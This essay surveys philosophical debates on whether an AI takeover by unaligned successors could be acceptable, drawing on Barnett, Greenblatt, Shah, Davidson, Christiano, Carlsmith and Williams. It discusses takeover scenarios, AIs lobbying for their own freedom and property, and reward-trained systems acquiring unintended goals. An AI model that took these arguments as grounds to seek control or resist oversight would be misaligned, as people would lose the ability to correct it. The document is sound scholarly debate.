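Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. His first piece of evidence is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Octopus brains and ours share almost no structures inherited from that worm. If octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, then consciousness has probably evolved at least twice and is unlikely to be a fluke.

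Octopuses and humans still have a lot in common. Both evolved by natural selection, and both have neurons, a body to feed and predators to avoid. We can therefore learn more from the example about evolved aliens than about machines.

Barnett's second piece of evidence is that most theories of consciousness concern what a mind does with information much more than what it is made of. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, many processes revise competing interpretations in parallel, with no central place where experience comes together. The conscious interpretations are those that have enough influence on what the creature goes on to remember, say and do. A machine could in principle process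 information in either of these ways.

In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), a human crew meets aliens who outthink them and can converse in fluent English but experience nothing. Self-awareness in the novel seems to be a waste of resources that capable minds are better off without. Fiction can't show that such aliens are likely, but this example makes it harder to assume that anything clever enough to run a civilisation must feel something.

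The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Barnett, gave a reason why machines might not feel pleasure or pain. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain seem to be part of how it learns. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This happens separately from the network's own computation, and the network never receives its error score as an input, so it would have nothing to experience as pain. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20 per cent, which he called a very made-up number. He was also unsure what to say about learning that happens while a system is in use.

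Biological theories rule out more machines than this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because he thinks feelings are closely connected to how an organism regulates its body and keeps itself alive. Integrated information theory has a similar implication for today's computers, though it doesn't make life a requirement. It identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause and effect within a system, and its supporters say that an ordinary digital computer has hardly any of this, whatever program it runs. On their view, a perfect simulation of an octopus on such a computer would feel nothing, although a machine with different hardware might have feelings.

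Experiments haven't settled the matter, and nobody yet has a test that both sides accept. In a large study published in *Nature* in 2025, supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. Another group, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, takes indicators of consciousness from several theories and looks for them in AI systems. This method assumes that the right sort of computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth disputes.

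One of Barnett's commenters traced much of the disagreement to Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as pure skill at achieving goals, which can exist without joy, curiosity or consciousness. Someone who holds this view won't be persuaded by the octopus example, because they doubt that consciousness has anything to do with the part of the octopus that solves problems.

Barnett's argument doesn't require certainty that AIs would be conscious. Suppose they have a 70 per cent chance of being conscious, while humans certainly are. If a conscious AI produced twice as much well-being as a human from the same matter and energy, the AI world would have an expected value of 1.4, compared with 1 for the human world. The factor of two is invented, but Barnett thinks engineers could make digital minds very compact, so a large advantage is possible. He also says consciousness may not be needed for preference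 utilitarians, who count the satisfaction of preferences whether or not anybody feels it.

### What humans would do with the future

Barnett's other two premises are that aligned AIs would help humans get what they want, and that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, people seldom show a strong desire to add conscious beings to the universe. When they do create them, Barnett says, they most often do so to use them, as when farmers raise animals for meat. People also like to keep wild places wild, regardless of how the animals there are faring. Aligned AIs would respect this wish, while unaligned ones might cover the same land with data centres running huge numbers of conscious minds.

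He also notes that no country has tried to raise its birth rate by forcing people to have children or by letting parents sell their children's labour, though strict total utilitarianism might well recommend such policies. He offers this as evidence that humans are poor utilitarians, but it could equally be evidence against total utilitarianism.

Barnett expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families, as people mostly do now. In 2019, about 3 per cent of a typical American household's spending went on voluntary gifts and charity. If he is right, whether conscious or unconscious minds make our goods will depend mainly on which do it more cheaply. An unaligned civilisation would face the same costs, so he sees no strong reason to expect more consciousness in one future than in the other.

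Shah objected that arguments of this kind can also support the opposite conclusion. AIs might lack the human intuitions that support utilitarianism as well as those that conflict with it, and an agent with neither is not a utilitarian. Barnett had suggested that AIs might care more than humans about reproducing, but Shah found the opposite more likely because most humans have children.

Barnett then compares what three moral views imply for alignment and for delaying advanced AI.

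| Moral view | Value of alignment | Value of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism about the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly about neutral if the delay is for alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Clearly positive if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| Caring about people alive now or soon | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Probably negative if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

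The last two rows differ on delay because AI might also save lives. Suppose a pause cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but postponed a cure for ageing by a century. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save 80 million lives in expectation, but billions of people would die of old age while waiting for the cure. Someone who cares about the species could accept that trade, but someone who cares only about the people alive now could not.

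The one-in-three figure comes from the economist Chad Jones. In his models, people whose enjoyment of wealth grows with its logarithm would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for the riches AI could bring. If the value of each extra pound falls faster than that, the benefit they can get from wealth is limited, and they become very cautious. Longer lives make them willing to accept more risk, because years of life gained can be weighed directly against years lost. The threshold in the table therefore depends on AI greatly extending lives or on people valuing extra wealth unusually highly.

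The table has no row for Yudkowsky or Soares, whose cosmopolitanism neither puts the human species first nor counts only satisfaction. Barnett says his three views aren't exhaustive. His result is about what total utilitarians should believe, so it can't show that someone who values more than satisfaction is mistaken.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted the utilitarian framing but disagreed with Barnett about where most value would come from. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argued that nearly all the moral value in the future will come from agents who are trying to create it, and that the experiences of workers who happen to be conscious while making something else would add very little by comparison.

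His reason is that optimisation is very powerful. A mind designed to make goods cheaply will produce only as much well-being as the job happens to involve, whereas a mind designed to have a wonderful life might produce vastly more with the same computing power. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources, and each unit used for ordinary business yields 1 unit of value as a by-product. If it uses everything for business, it gets 100 units of value. If it instead uses one unit to create good lives deliberately, and this yields 1,000, its total is 99 + 1,000, or 1,099, with over 90 per cent of the value coming from 1 per cent of the resources. If deliberate effort yielded only 10 per unit, the total would be 109, and most of the value would come from by-products.

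These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio, though Greenblatt thinks it is enormous. He also thinks people with altruistic aims might end up with much more than their share of the computing power. If they held a tenth of humanity's wealth and everyone else was competing for status, the status-seekers might bid for land on Earth or the best-looking stars and sell their computers cheaply.

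Christiano had made a similar point in 2018. An AI might want certain objects to exist, and those objects might be conscious and have valuable experiences. But he expected this to produce too little value to matter morally, because no one would be optimising for it. By-products can also be bad. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour well, and an agent that needed many workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason, even if it weren't cruel. Factory farms show how much suffering people can cause when they only want cheap meat.

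Barnett replied that Greenblatt had made the wrong distinction. If an AI gives itself an extremely intense and pleasant experience, he argued, that experience counts as much as one an altruist creates for somebody else. Selfish agents can also aim at well-being, though only their own, so he saw no reason to dismiss consumption.

This seems right but incomplete, and it makes the important contrast one between experiences somebody aims for and experiences nobody aims for. Greenblatt answered that about ten billion humans making themselves blissful would use the universe very inefficiently compared with someone who filled it with blissful minds. He also thought that AIs trained by current methods would probably care more about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences. Barnett thought the small number of humans supported his side, since a huge population of moderately well-off AIs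 might contain more happiness than a small population of very rich people. Greenblatt thought both amounts would be negligible compared with what somebody could produce on purpose.

The dispute then depends on whether humans are more likely than unaligned AIs to aim at the good. Shah thought so, because we know that some humans already do, and he offered a simple model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, with equal weight. A human future therefore gives your values a weight of one in a thousand. The AIs hold a thousand sets drawn at random from the same million. The chance that yours is among them is one in a thousand, and even then it gets only a thousandth of the weight, so its expected weight is one in a million, a thousand times less than in the human future.

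The model gives this result for any values that some human holds, including very bad ones. It also assumes that the AIs' values have no connection with ours. Barnett denies this because developers train AIs on human writing. He also objected that every new generation of humans is, to some extent, a fresh draw of values. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, and we don't normally treat the birth of our grandchildren as a disaster for our values. Shah said that future generations with terrible values would be bad, but that he expected to have far more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

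Barnett thinks creating lots of good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at. He compares it to building pyramids, which many civilisations could think of because the shape is simple. Shah thinks humans came to utilitarianism largely because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he doubts that AIs will have the same combination of traits. Both views are speculative, since nobody has encountered such minds.

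Despite their long argument, Barnett, Shah and Greenblatt agree on a good deal. Barnett saw a more than 30 per cent chance, and perhaps more than 40, that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards, and Shah agreed that it plausibly is. Greenblatt estimated that, by his own values, handing the future to other humans would keep 5 to 20 per cent of its possible value, and handing it to unaligned AIs would keep 1 to 5 per cent. He therefore has good reason to prefer the human future, though on his figures most of the value is lost either way.

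He also pointed out that Barnett's position surprisingly implies that Barnett should campaign for humanity to hand over most of its resources to a carefully built successor, which is close to what Shiller proposed. If neither humans nor unaligned AIs will try very hard to create value, a successor that did try would be far better than both.

### Keeping the choice open

Another commenter argued that total utilitarians should support alignment, and perhaps a pause, even if they think Barnett is right about the value of AI lives. If humans keep control and later discover that AIs with strange values would fill the universe with happiness, humans can still let those AIs do it. But if the AIs take over first and turn out to feel nothing, humans probably won't be able to reverse the takeover.

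Barnett answered that this treats waiting as neutral when it isn't. People now alive will die over the coming decades, and other people with other values will replace them. So our generation can either leave the future to the next generation of humans or develop AI, which risks an AI takeover but might also let people now alive live much longer. He thinks that calling the first option "keeping our options open" assumes that the human species' values are special.

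Part of this answer is convincing, since an option is worth having only if whoever holds it will use it well. Greenblatt made the same point from the other side, that human control preserves option value from your point of view only if humanity will see things roughly as you do and choose sensibly. Shiller expected his readers to resist even a painless and voluntary replacement by happier beings, because people are attached to their own species. Future humans may feel the same, in which case they could keep the option for a million years without ever using it.

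But Barnett's answer doesn't remove the asymmetry. Our grandchildren may be strangers to us, but they would inherit a choice that humans would probably lose for good after a takeover, and they would know much more than we do about which minds are conscious. A total utilitarian who thinks the two futures are about equally good therefore has some reason to wait, if future humans have even a modest chance of acting on what they learn. People would die because of the delay, which may be decisive for somebody who cares mainly about people alive now, but matters much less to a utilitarian who adds up welfare over billions of years.

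### Which humans would be in charge

The argument so far has assumed that humans would all be in charge together. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that it would be worse for one person or a small group to seize the world using AI than for the AI itself to take over, though he calls his argument a rough research note.

Davidson begins with ordinary cases. Natural selection often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers, by contrast, reward their AIs for being honest, patient and kind, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a child. He found the systems of early 2025 nicer than most people, and he expected future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

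However, the comparison can reverse once we consider which agents would seize the world. Suppose we score agents' values out of ten. Humans average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 7 with a standard deviation of 3, because we are much less sure about them. If only agents scoring below 4 would take over, about one in six of each group would do so, and their average scores would be about 3.5 for the humans and 2.4 for the AIs. (The numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with this shape.) Although the AIs have better values on average, the ones that take over have worse values than the humans who do.

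Davidson gives reasons to think the real reversal is smaller. Whether an agent seizes power depends partly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and partly on what it wants in the long run. Developers might give an AI decent aims but fail to make it obedient. The humans who would take over the world are also likely to be unusually bad. They may be vengeful or sadistic, traits he thinks are less likely in an AI because its developers would try to keep them out. A dictator who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people, but one who enjoys cruelty could still do so. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

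He is least sure about how developers will train later systems. If they mostly reward AIs for completing automated tasks, the AIs may come to care about tidy code, steady progress and not wasting time. He thinks such AIs might waste large parts of the future, but he still expects them to create a good deal of value if they have also had some training in kindness.

On LessWrong, critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* focused on this weakness. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought that the argument held if alignment is easy and failed if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be after one. Another critic pointed to experiments in which networks trained by reward learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. This critic also argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than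 a human one to end in human extinction, since most of what humans want, beyond food and safety, involves other humans. Even a tyrant usually wants people to love or fear him, and things may improve as long as people survive.

A defender of Davidson's view replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, so their behaviour tells us little about what a tyrant would do without that need. A dictator who could replace his subjects with funnier, better-looking and more loyal AIs might well do so. The critic thought that most people would still want real human company, but neither could cite a human who had ever held that much power.

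For a total utilitarian, a future under a human dictator who wanted only admirers could lose almost all its value, and a future under an AI that wanted company of its own might be better. Greenblatt's and Shah's arguments rely on a human future in which many people keep some share of the resources, including the few who would use theirs to create good lives. Those few could not do so if one person had taken everything.

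## The view that some non-human successors would be acceptable

Christiano thinks that whether we should accept non-human successors depends on which agents they are. Yudkowsky expects almost any agent with unfamiliar values to waste the universe, while Barnett's total utilitarian doesn't mind what the agents want. In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see take over, and called this his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. He told Robert Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* that neither the people who welcome such AIs nor those who dismiss them had really engaged with how hard the question is.

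### How good a successor would have to be

If AI systems spread through the universe and achieve their goals, this could be good because they are trying to do what we want, or because we would be glad to see them get what they want. Christiano works mostly on making AIs that do what we want, but he guessed that the value we might find in unaligned AIs getting what they want would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value we lose by building them. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

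Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. The threshold is higher if someone else would use the space after we died out. For example, if aliens would create a future worth 40, the gamble is worth 90 + 4, or 94. Christiano asks mainly whether we would appreciate what the successor does with all the other stars and galaxies, and mostly sets aside what happens to people on Earth.

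That standard is high enough that an AI certain to produce a future worth 25 would fail it, even though such a future is far better than nothing. Christiano's 25 per cent is also an average over AIs that may differ enormously. Perhaps a quarter of them would do about as well as an aligned AI and the rest would produce nothing of value, in which case telling them apart would be very useful.

### Children and PepsiCo

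Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that a paperclip maximiser would be a disaster, but expect real AIs to have more interesting aims. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to our children and imagining them spreading through space, making some strange equivalent of art. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and making some strange equivalent of profit. People create companies too, and a company can be very good at growing even if its growth isn't obviously worth anything. Christiano doesn't think either comparison is accurate, and he allows that PepsiCo's profits might turn out to be valuable in themselves.

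An automated PepsiCo might also be conscious, and then its welfare would matter. Christiano separates whether an AI is a moral patient from whether we should want its preferences to shape the universe. Wiblin illustrated the difference with pigs. He wants them to have good lives, but he wouldn't give them a large share of the economy to organise as they would like.

Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions. Developers can train AIs to seem sympathetic, so an AI that wanted "random garbage" could still plead movingly for its freedom and property. He told 80,000 Hours that AIs would be the most effective lobbyists in such a debate, and that people might worry more about seeming bigoted than about what the AIs would do with their power. He held these views with about 40 per cent confidence. He also sees the opposite danger, because humans are often terrible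 to creatures that deserve sympathy.

An optimist could answer that PepsiCo-like minds would be rare, because natural selection gave humans a jumble of drives rather than a single-minded desire for paperclips, and training an AI might do something similar. Christiano describes this argument without endorsing it. His own case for acceptable successors also involves evolution, but it relies on fairness rather than on the appeal of what evolution produces.

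### The golden rule among civilisations

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling. He sees it as more than a bargain, because he also wants to help very poor people and animals on factory farms, who can offer him little in return. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri for many of the same reasons he would hesitate to let one country cheat another.

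Christiano suggests that our relationship with an unaligned AI might be like our relationship with hypothetical aliens from Alpha Centauri, except that we have all the power because we got here first. If we use that power to prevent any unaligned AI from existing, we may run a serious risk of going extinct or building something that nobody wants. He suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand control to a completely alien mind.

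The argument is clearest behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose a rule without knowing which position they will occupy. If we didn't know whether we would be the species that evolved first or the one it might create, we would want a rule that was fair to both. But this works only if the two positions are alike. Christiano would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we did, with the same chance of each. An AI that a company trains to do useful work clearly doesn't meet that condition.

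### The simulation test

Christiano imagines a case where the two positions are alike, though he admits that this way of building AI is "hideously intractable". We simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, we show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would be better placed than we are. They might run at a thousand times our speed, so they would soon overtake us, and no ecological disaster could starve them. They would also have less to fear from any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

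If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, but civilisations with similar values would, on average, receive just as many worlds elsewhere. The universe would contain the same mixture of values as before, and nobody would have taken the 10 per cent risk of extinction.

Some civilisations, however, wouldn't hand over their worlds. Suppose that 100 generous civilisations hand over their worlds and 100 selfish ones don't, and that half of all simulated civilisations are generous. The generous civilisations will then give 50 worlds to other generous civilisations and 50 to selfish ones. The selfish ones will have those 50 as well as any of their own that they haven't lost in an AI disaster. Christiano proposes examining each simulated civilisation and releasing it only if it would hand control to others in our position rather than risk extinction. Generous civilisations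 would then control all 100 of the worlds handed over. If the original owners had gambled on alignment instead, they could have expected to keep 90.

Generosity alone can't be the test, because a civilisation that would hand its world to anybody is no better than a random choice. The civilisation we choose must also examine its own successors. In the discussion of the essay, one reader described a network of civilisations, each with some chance of passing control to each of the others. Control keeps passing until it reaches a civilisation that solves alignment or goes extinct. A civilisation that wants control to reach a good successor should look for a group whose members mostly pass it to one another. Enough members must have some chance of solving alignment, and they must be fairly easy to identify without simulating every civilisation in detail.

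Even a selfish civilisation might have a reason to cooperate. If such tests are common, we might be a simulated civilisation being tested, not the examiners. In that case, we would get out of the simulation by being generous. Christiano thinks this argument could persuade someone who cares only about her own interests, provided that the examiners can tell real generosity from pretence.

He doesn't expect anyone to run the test, and a person who cares about wild animals might object to simulating their evolution. He uses the test to show that at least one kind of unaligned successor would be acceptable, and we would then have to work out which others are. For example, he asks whether it would matter if the simulated planets were 10 per cent smaller than real ones, or if we rigged some of the randomness to make life more likely. He has a weak intuition that neither change would matter much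 morally. Even if he is right, both changes are much smaller than the difference between an evolved civilisation and an AI trained to do office work.

The test also doesn't show that we would like what the successor did. Christiano acknowledges that an evolved civilisation might be much worse than ours by our own values. The exchange appeals to someone willing to judge from behind the veil of ignorance, or who believes that other civilisations really are doing the same for creatures like us.

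### Whether anyone could run the test

One critic doubted that we could predict how a civilisation would behave after its release. A civilisation that we can simulate perfectly must use less computing power than we do, and any civilisation that it simulates must use less still. If we relied on perfect simulation, control could therefore pass only to smaller civilisations. To choose a larger one, we would have to predict its behaviour in situations we couldn't simulate, and we know very little about how alien societies work. The critic thought this might be about as hard as alignment, and that anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align an AI instead.

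Christiano replied that we could simulate individuals and small groups making the most important decisions, show them faked results of large computations, and recruit some of the aliens to explain the rest. He imagined predicting what the modern world would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at once. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times as much computation.

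This answers the concern about cost better than the concern about reliability. A hundred thousand people might decide quite differently from billions of people with rival governments, and anyone who suspected a test would have a strong reason to behave well.

### Kindness as a value and as a policy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, asked Christiano whether the golden rule is one of our values or a policy that follows from them. Someone might care about aliens for their own sake, or she might care only about humans but treat aliens kindly because agents who reason as she does will then treat humans kindly. Dai worried that a person who acted on both reasons would count the same consideration twice.

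Suppose someone feels that an alien's interests deserve half as much weight as a human's, and suppose this feeling is a rough sense of what cooperation requires. If she makes that half part of her values and then adds another half for the sake of cooperation, she gives aliens as much weight as humans, twice what she originally thought right.

Christiano answered that the golden rule is an intuition we have before we separate values from decisions. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about what to value. He also said he might endorse some of the double counting.

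### Whether an acceptable successor is simply an aligned one

Another reader thought that the essay had only described alignment in a roundabout way. The reader argued that we would give the universe to a simulated civilisation because we hoped it would be friendly, and saw no reason not to call it aligned if it was. This is partly a dispute about words. In Christiano's sense, the simulated civilisation isn't aligned, because it is pursuing its own aims, even if they resemble ours. The reader accepted that Christiano's definition cleared up much of the confusion.

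One reader suggested instead that a successor is acceptable if I can imagine wanting what it wants after changing only inessential facts about myself. For instance, I can easily imagine having grown up to love different music, but not so easily having grown up to love cruelty. The reader didn't claim to know which facts are essential.

Neither proposal covers every successor that might pass Christiano's test. In the game of musical chairs, we might release a civilisation whose aims we don't care about because others are releasing civilisations more like ours. Dai called such a successor "indirectly good", since the benefit to our values occurs elsewhere. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about these successors than about ones whose own actions we would value.

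### Cooperation with distant agents

An agent could be indirectly good without any simulations. Suppose an exact copy of you is in another room, and each of you can either keep one pound or send the other three pounds. Your choice doesn't affect the copy's, but the two will almost certainly be the same, so you can expect to get three pounds if you send the money and one if you keep it. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what you should expect to happen given that you do it, you should send the money. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what the act brings about, you should keep it.

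In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld applied this reasoning to agents in parts of the universe too distant for any signal to reach. These agents don't have to be exact copies of us, as long as our decisions give some evidence about theirs. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Lukas Finnveden considers its practical consequences in *Implications of ECL*.

Finnveden imagines a supporter of faction A who can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both factions want, such as preventing a disaster. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice. If she works for the common good, A loses a little influence on her planet, but her choice is evidence that B's supporters are doing the same elsewhere, where A gains. Finnveden thinks this argument matters most to people who want to create happy lives and people who mainly want to prevent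 suffering, and that each group should help the other when doing so requires little sacrifice.

By the same reasoning, we should give some weight to what alien civilisations want, even if we see nothing good in it. How much depends on how closely their decisions correlate with ours. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least a tenth as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share his values will do. On that guess, he should give the values of the first group at least a tenth of the weight he gives his own. He would be surprised if the figure for random aliens were more than half.

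He also estimates that aliens would never use about a third of the space we could reach first. Suppose aliens would take the other two-thirds if we died out, and that we give their values half the weight of ours. Our extinction would then eliminate all the value of the first third and half the value of the rest, or two-thirds of the total. On these figures, cooperation makes extinction less bad but still very bad.

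The argument for weighing the values of misaligned AIs is weaker, because their minds and situations are probably less like ours. Finnveden isn't sure this argument gives us any reason to benefit them. If it does, the reason applies to AIs that care about what happens across the whole universe and accept this sort of reasoning themselves, and many AIs might do neither. He thinks it unlikely that the argument would halve the value of preventing an AI takeover.

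Someone who cares only about the part of the universe she can affect, or who accepts causal decision theory, can ignore all this. For everyone else, the weight agents deserve oddly depends on what they want and how they reason, not on whether their world is any good. The lattice builders might therefore deserve some weight even if they feel nothing.

### Distinct individuals

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander is more concerned with what a successor civilisation itself would be like. He wants it to be conscious, to have some interest in art and philosophy, and to contain many distinct individuals. AI seemed to him to be on track for individuality, since millions of copies of a model like GPT already run separately. But he wasn't sure that many GPTs working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind.

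A total utilitarian has no reason to care whether our successor is one mind or many, as long as one enormous mind enjoys as much well-being as a billion small ones would. But someone who values friendship, argument or politics does have a reason, because these require at least two minds that can want different things. A better test for this than counting bodies is whether a civilisation's parts could disagree and act independently. Alexander's paperclip maximiser may have many separate centres, because signals take years to travel between stars, but they all have the same goal. Copies that began identical might pass the test if different experiences changed what they wanted.

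### Being nicer than Clippy

A civilisation could have many individuals and still exterminate its neighbours. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith considers how agents should treat others who don't share their values. He points out that a total utilitarian with unlimited power looks uncomfortably like the paperclip maximiser, nicknamed Clippy. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so in theory she would want to take us apart and use our atoms to produce more of it.

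Carlsmith thinks we differ from Clippy, or should, in being nice, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight in themselves. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them. A nice agent needn't adopt the aliens' preferences as its own, and certainly shouldn't if they are sadists. Carlsmith also says we should try to be agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they found out they were about to create us. His essay is mainly about how humans should behave, but this standard works just as well for judging a successor.

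Carlsmith imagines a liberal society that includes a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do with things that are properly theirs "meddling preferences". The sect shares Clippy's love of paperclips but doesn't kill people or take their property, which is part of what makes Clippy frightening. Carlsmith separates that fear from the worry that Clippy's values will steer the whole future.

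Liberal tolerance doesn't allow people to torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith thinks it shouldn't allow them to torture digital minds on a home computer either. But he thinks that if you woke up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers who didn't suffer and weren't especially happy, you should probably leave them mostly alone, and perhaps move to another planet, even if you had the power to convert their factories to something more fun.

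The sect seems harmless partly because it owns only some houses and warehouses, while other people own everything else. If its members legally acquired every galaxy, they would cross nobody's boundaries, but almost everything would still be paperclips. So even a successor that respected boundaries would have to share power for the future to contain much besides its own favourite thing. Carlsmith sees AI risk as largely an extension of the problem human societies already face in balancing power between people who want different things. He admits that it is often unclear when something becomes someone's property, especially for galaxies that nobody has reached.

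### Why Christiano still prefers alignment

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His main reason, which a commenter also raised against Barnett, is that humans who keep control can still hand it over later. He also fears that we couldn't correct an overly optimistic guess, because we get to build AI only once. He told 80,000 Hours that a successor half as good as humanity would still be half as bad as extinction, and that a factor of two wouldn't be decisive.

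Christiano therefore treats good successors as a backup plan, in case alignment turns out to be too difficult. If successful alignment is worth 100, a failed attempt is worth 25 (his guess for unaligned AI in general), and a known good successor is worth 90, then attempting alignment is better only if it has more than about an 87 per cent chance of success. If we were only 70 per cent sure that the successor was good, and a bad one would be worth nothing, its expected value would fall to 63. Attempting alignment would then be better with any chance of success above about 51 per cent. These sums leave out the value of having more time to think, which favours alignment further. The backup plan also depends heavily on our ability to recognise a good successor. In 2018, Christiano said that people had put very little effort into this problem, even compared with alignment.

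## The view that humans may favour a human future

Christiano would hand the universe only to a successor that used it nearly as well as an aligned AI would. Humanity's claim to the future would then depend on a comparison we might lose. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), argued that we need not win any such comparison to take our own side. He was answering Peter Singer and others who regard the preference for humans as a prejudice, which they call speciesism.

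Williams's claim is about what humans may do, not how good their world is. A mother who carries her own child out of a fire before her neighbour's needn't believe her child is better. Someone could likewise fight for a human future while admitting that the lattice builders' world is as good as ours. Philosophers call reasons like the mother's agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. The lattice builders would have the same sort of reason to side with one another.

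### Mattering to somebody

Williams thinks that Europeans long assumed that humans mattered to the universe as a whole. Renaissance writers praised man as the most perfect of creatures and Luther thought him wretchedly fallen, but both assumed that God was watching closely. Some modern writers conclude from the size of space that we hardly matter at all. Williams says they are still imagining a cosmic measure of importance, on which we score very low. If there is no cosmic point of view, there is no such measure, and human activities can matter only from somebody's point of view, of which ours is the only one we know.

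People who want a further reason for favouring humans usually mention intelligence, language or culture. Williams asks why those should count when being human doesn't. He thinks that replying that the world is better for containing intelligence brings back the cosmic point of view. Even if it were simply better for one sort of animal to flourish, that animal might not be us, since the variety of insects is among evolution's most spectacular products. We value intelligence because of the kind of creature we are, and we value human beings too. The philosopher Christopher Grau, who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), concludes that neither preference has a firmer foundation than the other.

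Many utilitarians would appeal here to an ideal observer, who knows everything and takes on everybody's suffering equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that an observer who also took in the world's happiness would want to destroy the planet only if misery outweighed happiness. Grau answers that a sane person in such torment would find the added pleasures little consolation. That may be true, but a person's inability to bear the misery doesn't show that it outweighs the happiness. For example, someone might be unable to read the casualty lists of a war and still be right that fighting the war saved lives.

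A moral realist can also reject Williams's starting point, since pain might be bad whether or not it matters from a cosmic point of view. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, while Williams thought a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by reasoning soundly from what she already cares about. Grau adds that even if Savulescu is right that some reasons don't depend on what we care about, humans might have a reason of that kind to care about humanity.

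### Aliens who mean well

Animals can't argue with us, so Williams thinks our only question about them is how we should treat them. Intelligent aliens would also raise the question of how to live with them. He imagines visitors who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

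The resisters would appeal to loyalty, much as members of a small nation do when a larger one wants to absorb it. Williams thinks we already use this idea whenever we help people simply because they are human, and that we seldom notice because no other species on Earth could make the same appeal for itself. He admits that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. He also allows that humans and aliens might share some moral principles, but these wouldn't necessarily show how the two species should live together. They might do best to keep their distance and agree not to attack each other.

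Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, decide that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Someone who has rejected every preference for humans as a prejudice might have to agree, and if she hesitated, she couldn't be sure that her hesitation wasn't prejudice too. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't prove that humans would be right to resist, but he finds nothing to loathe in their sense of themselves as a species, and he thinks that people who try to justify everything human to some higher authority will end up deceiving or hating themselves.

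Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever see no alternative to removing us, but he thought that if this were the case, we should overcome the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu said self-interest could justify fighting back. Grau objects that this answers a different question, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally right.

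### The right not to be killed

Anyone who believes in rights has a better answer to Williams's challenge. Rights were Alexander's reason for resisting the alien fleet. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he says it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He also thinks that aliens who want to kill humanity aren't as superior as they believe.

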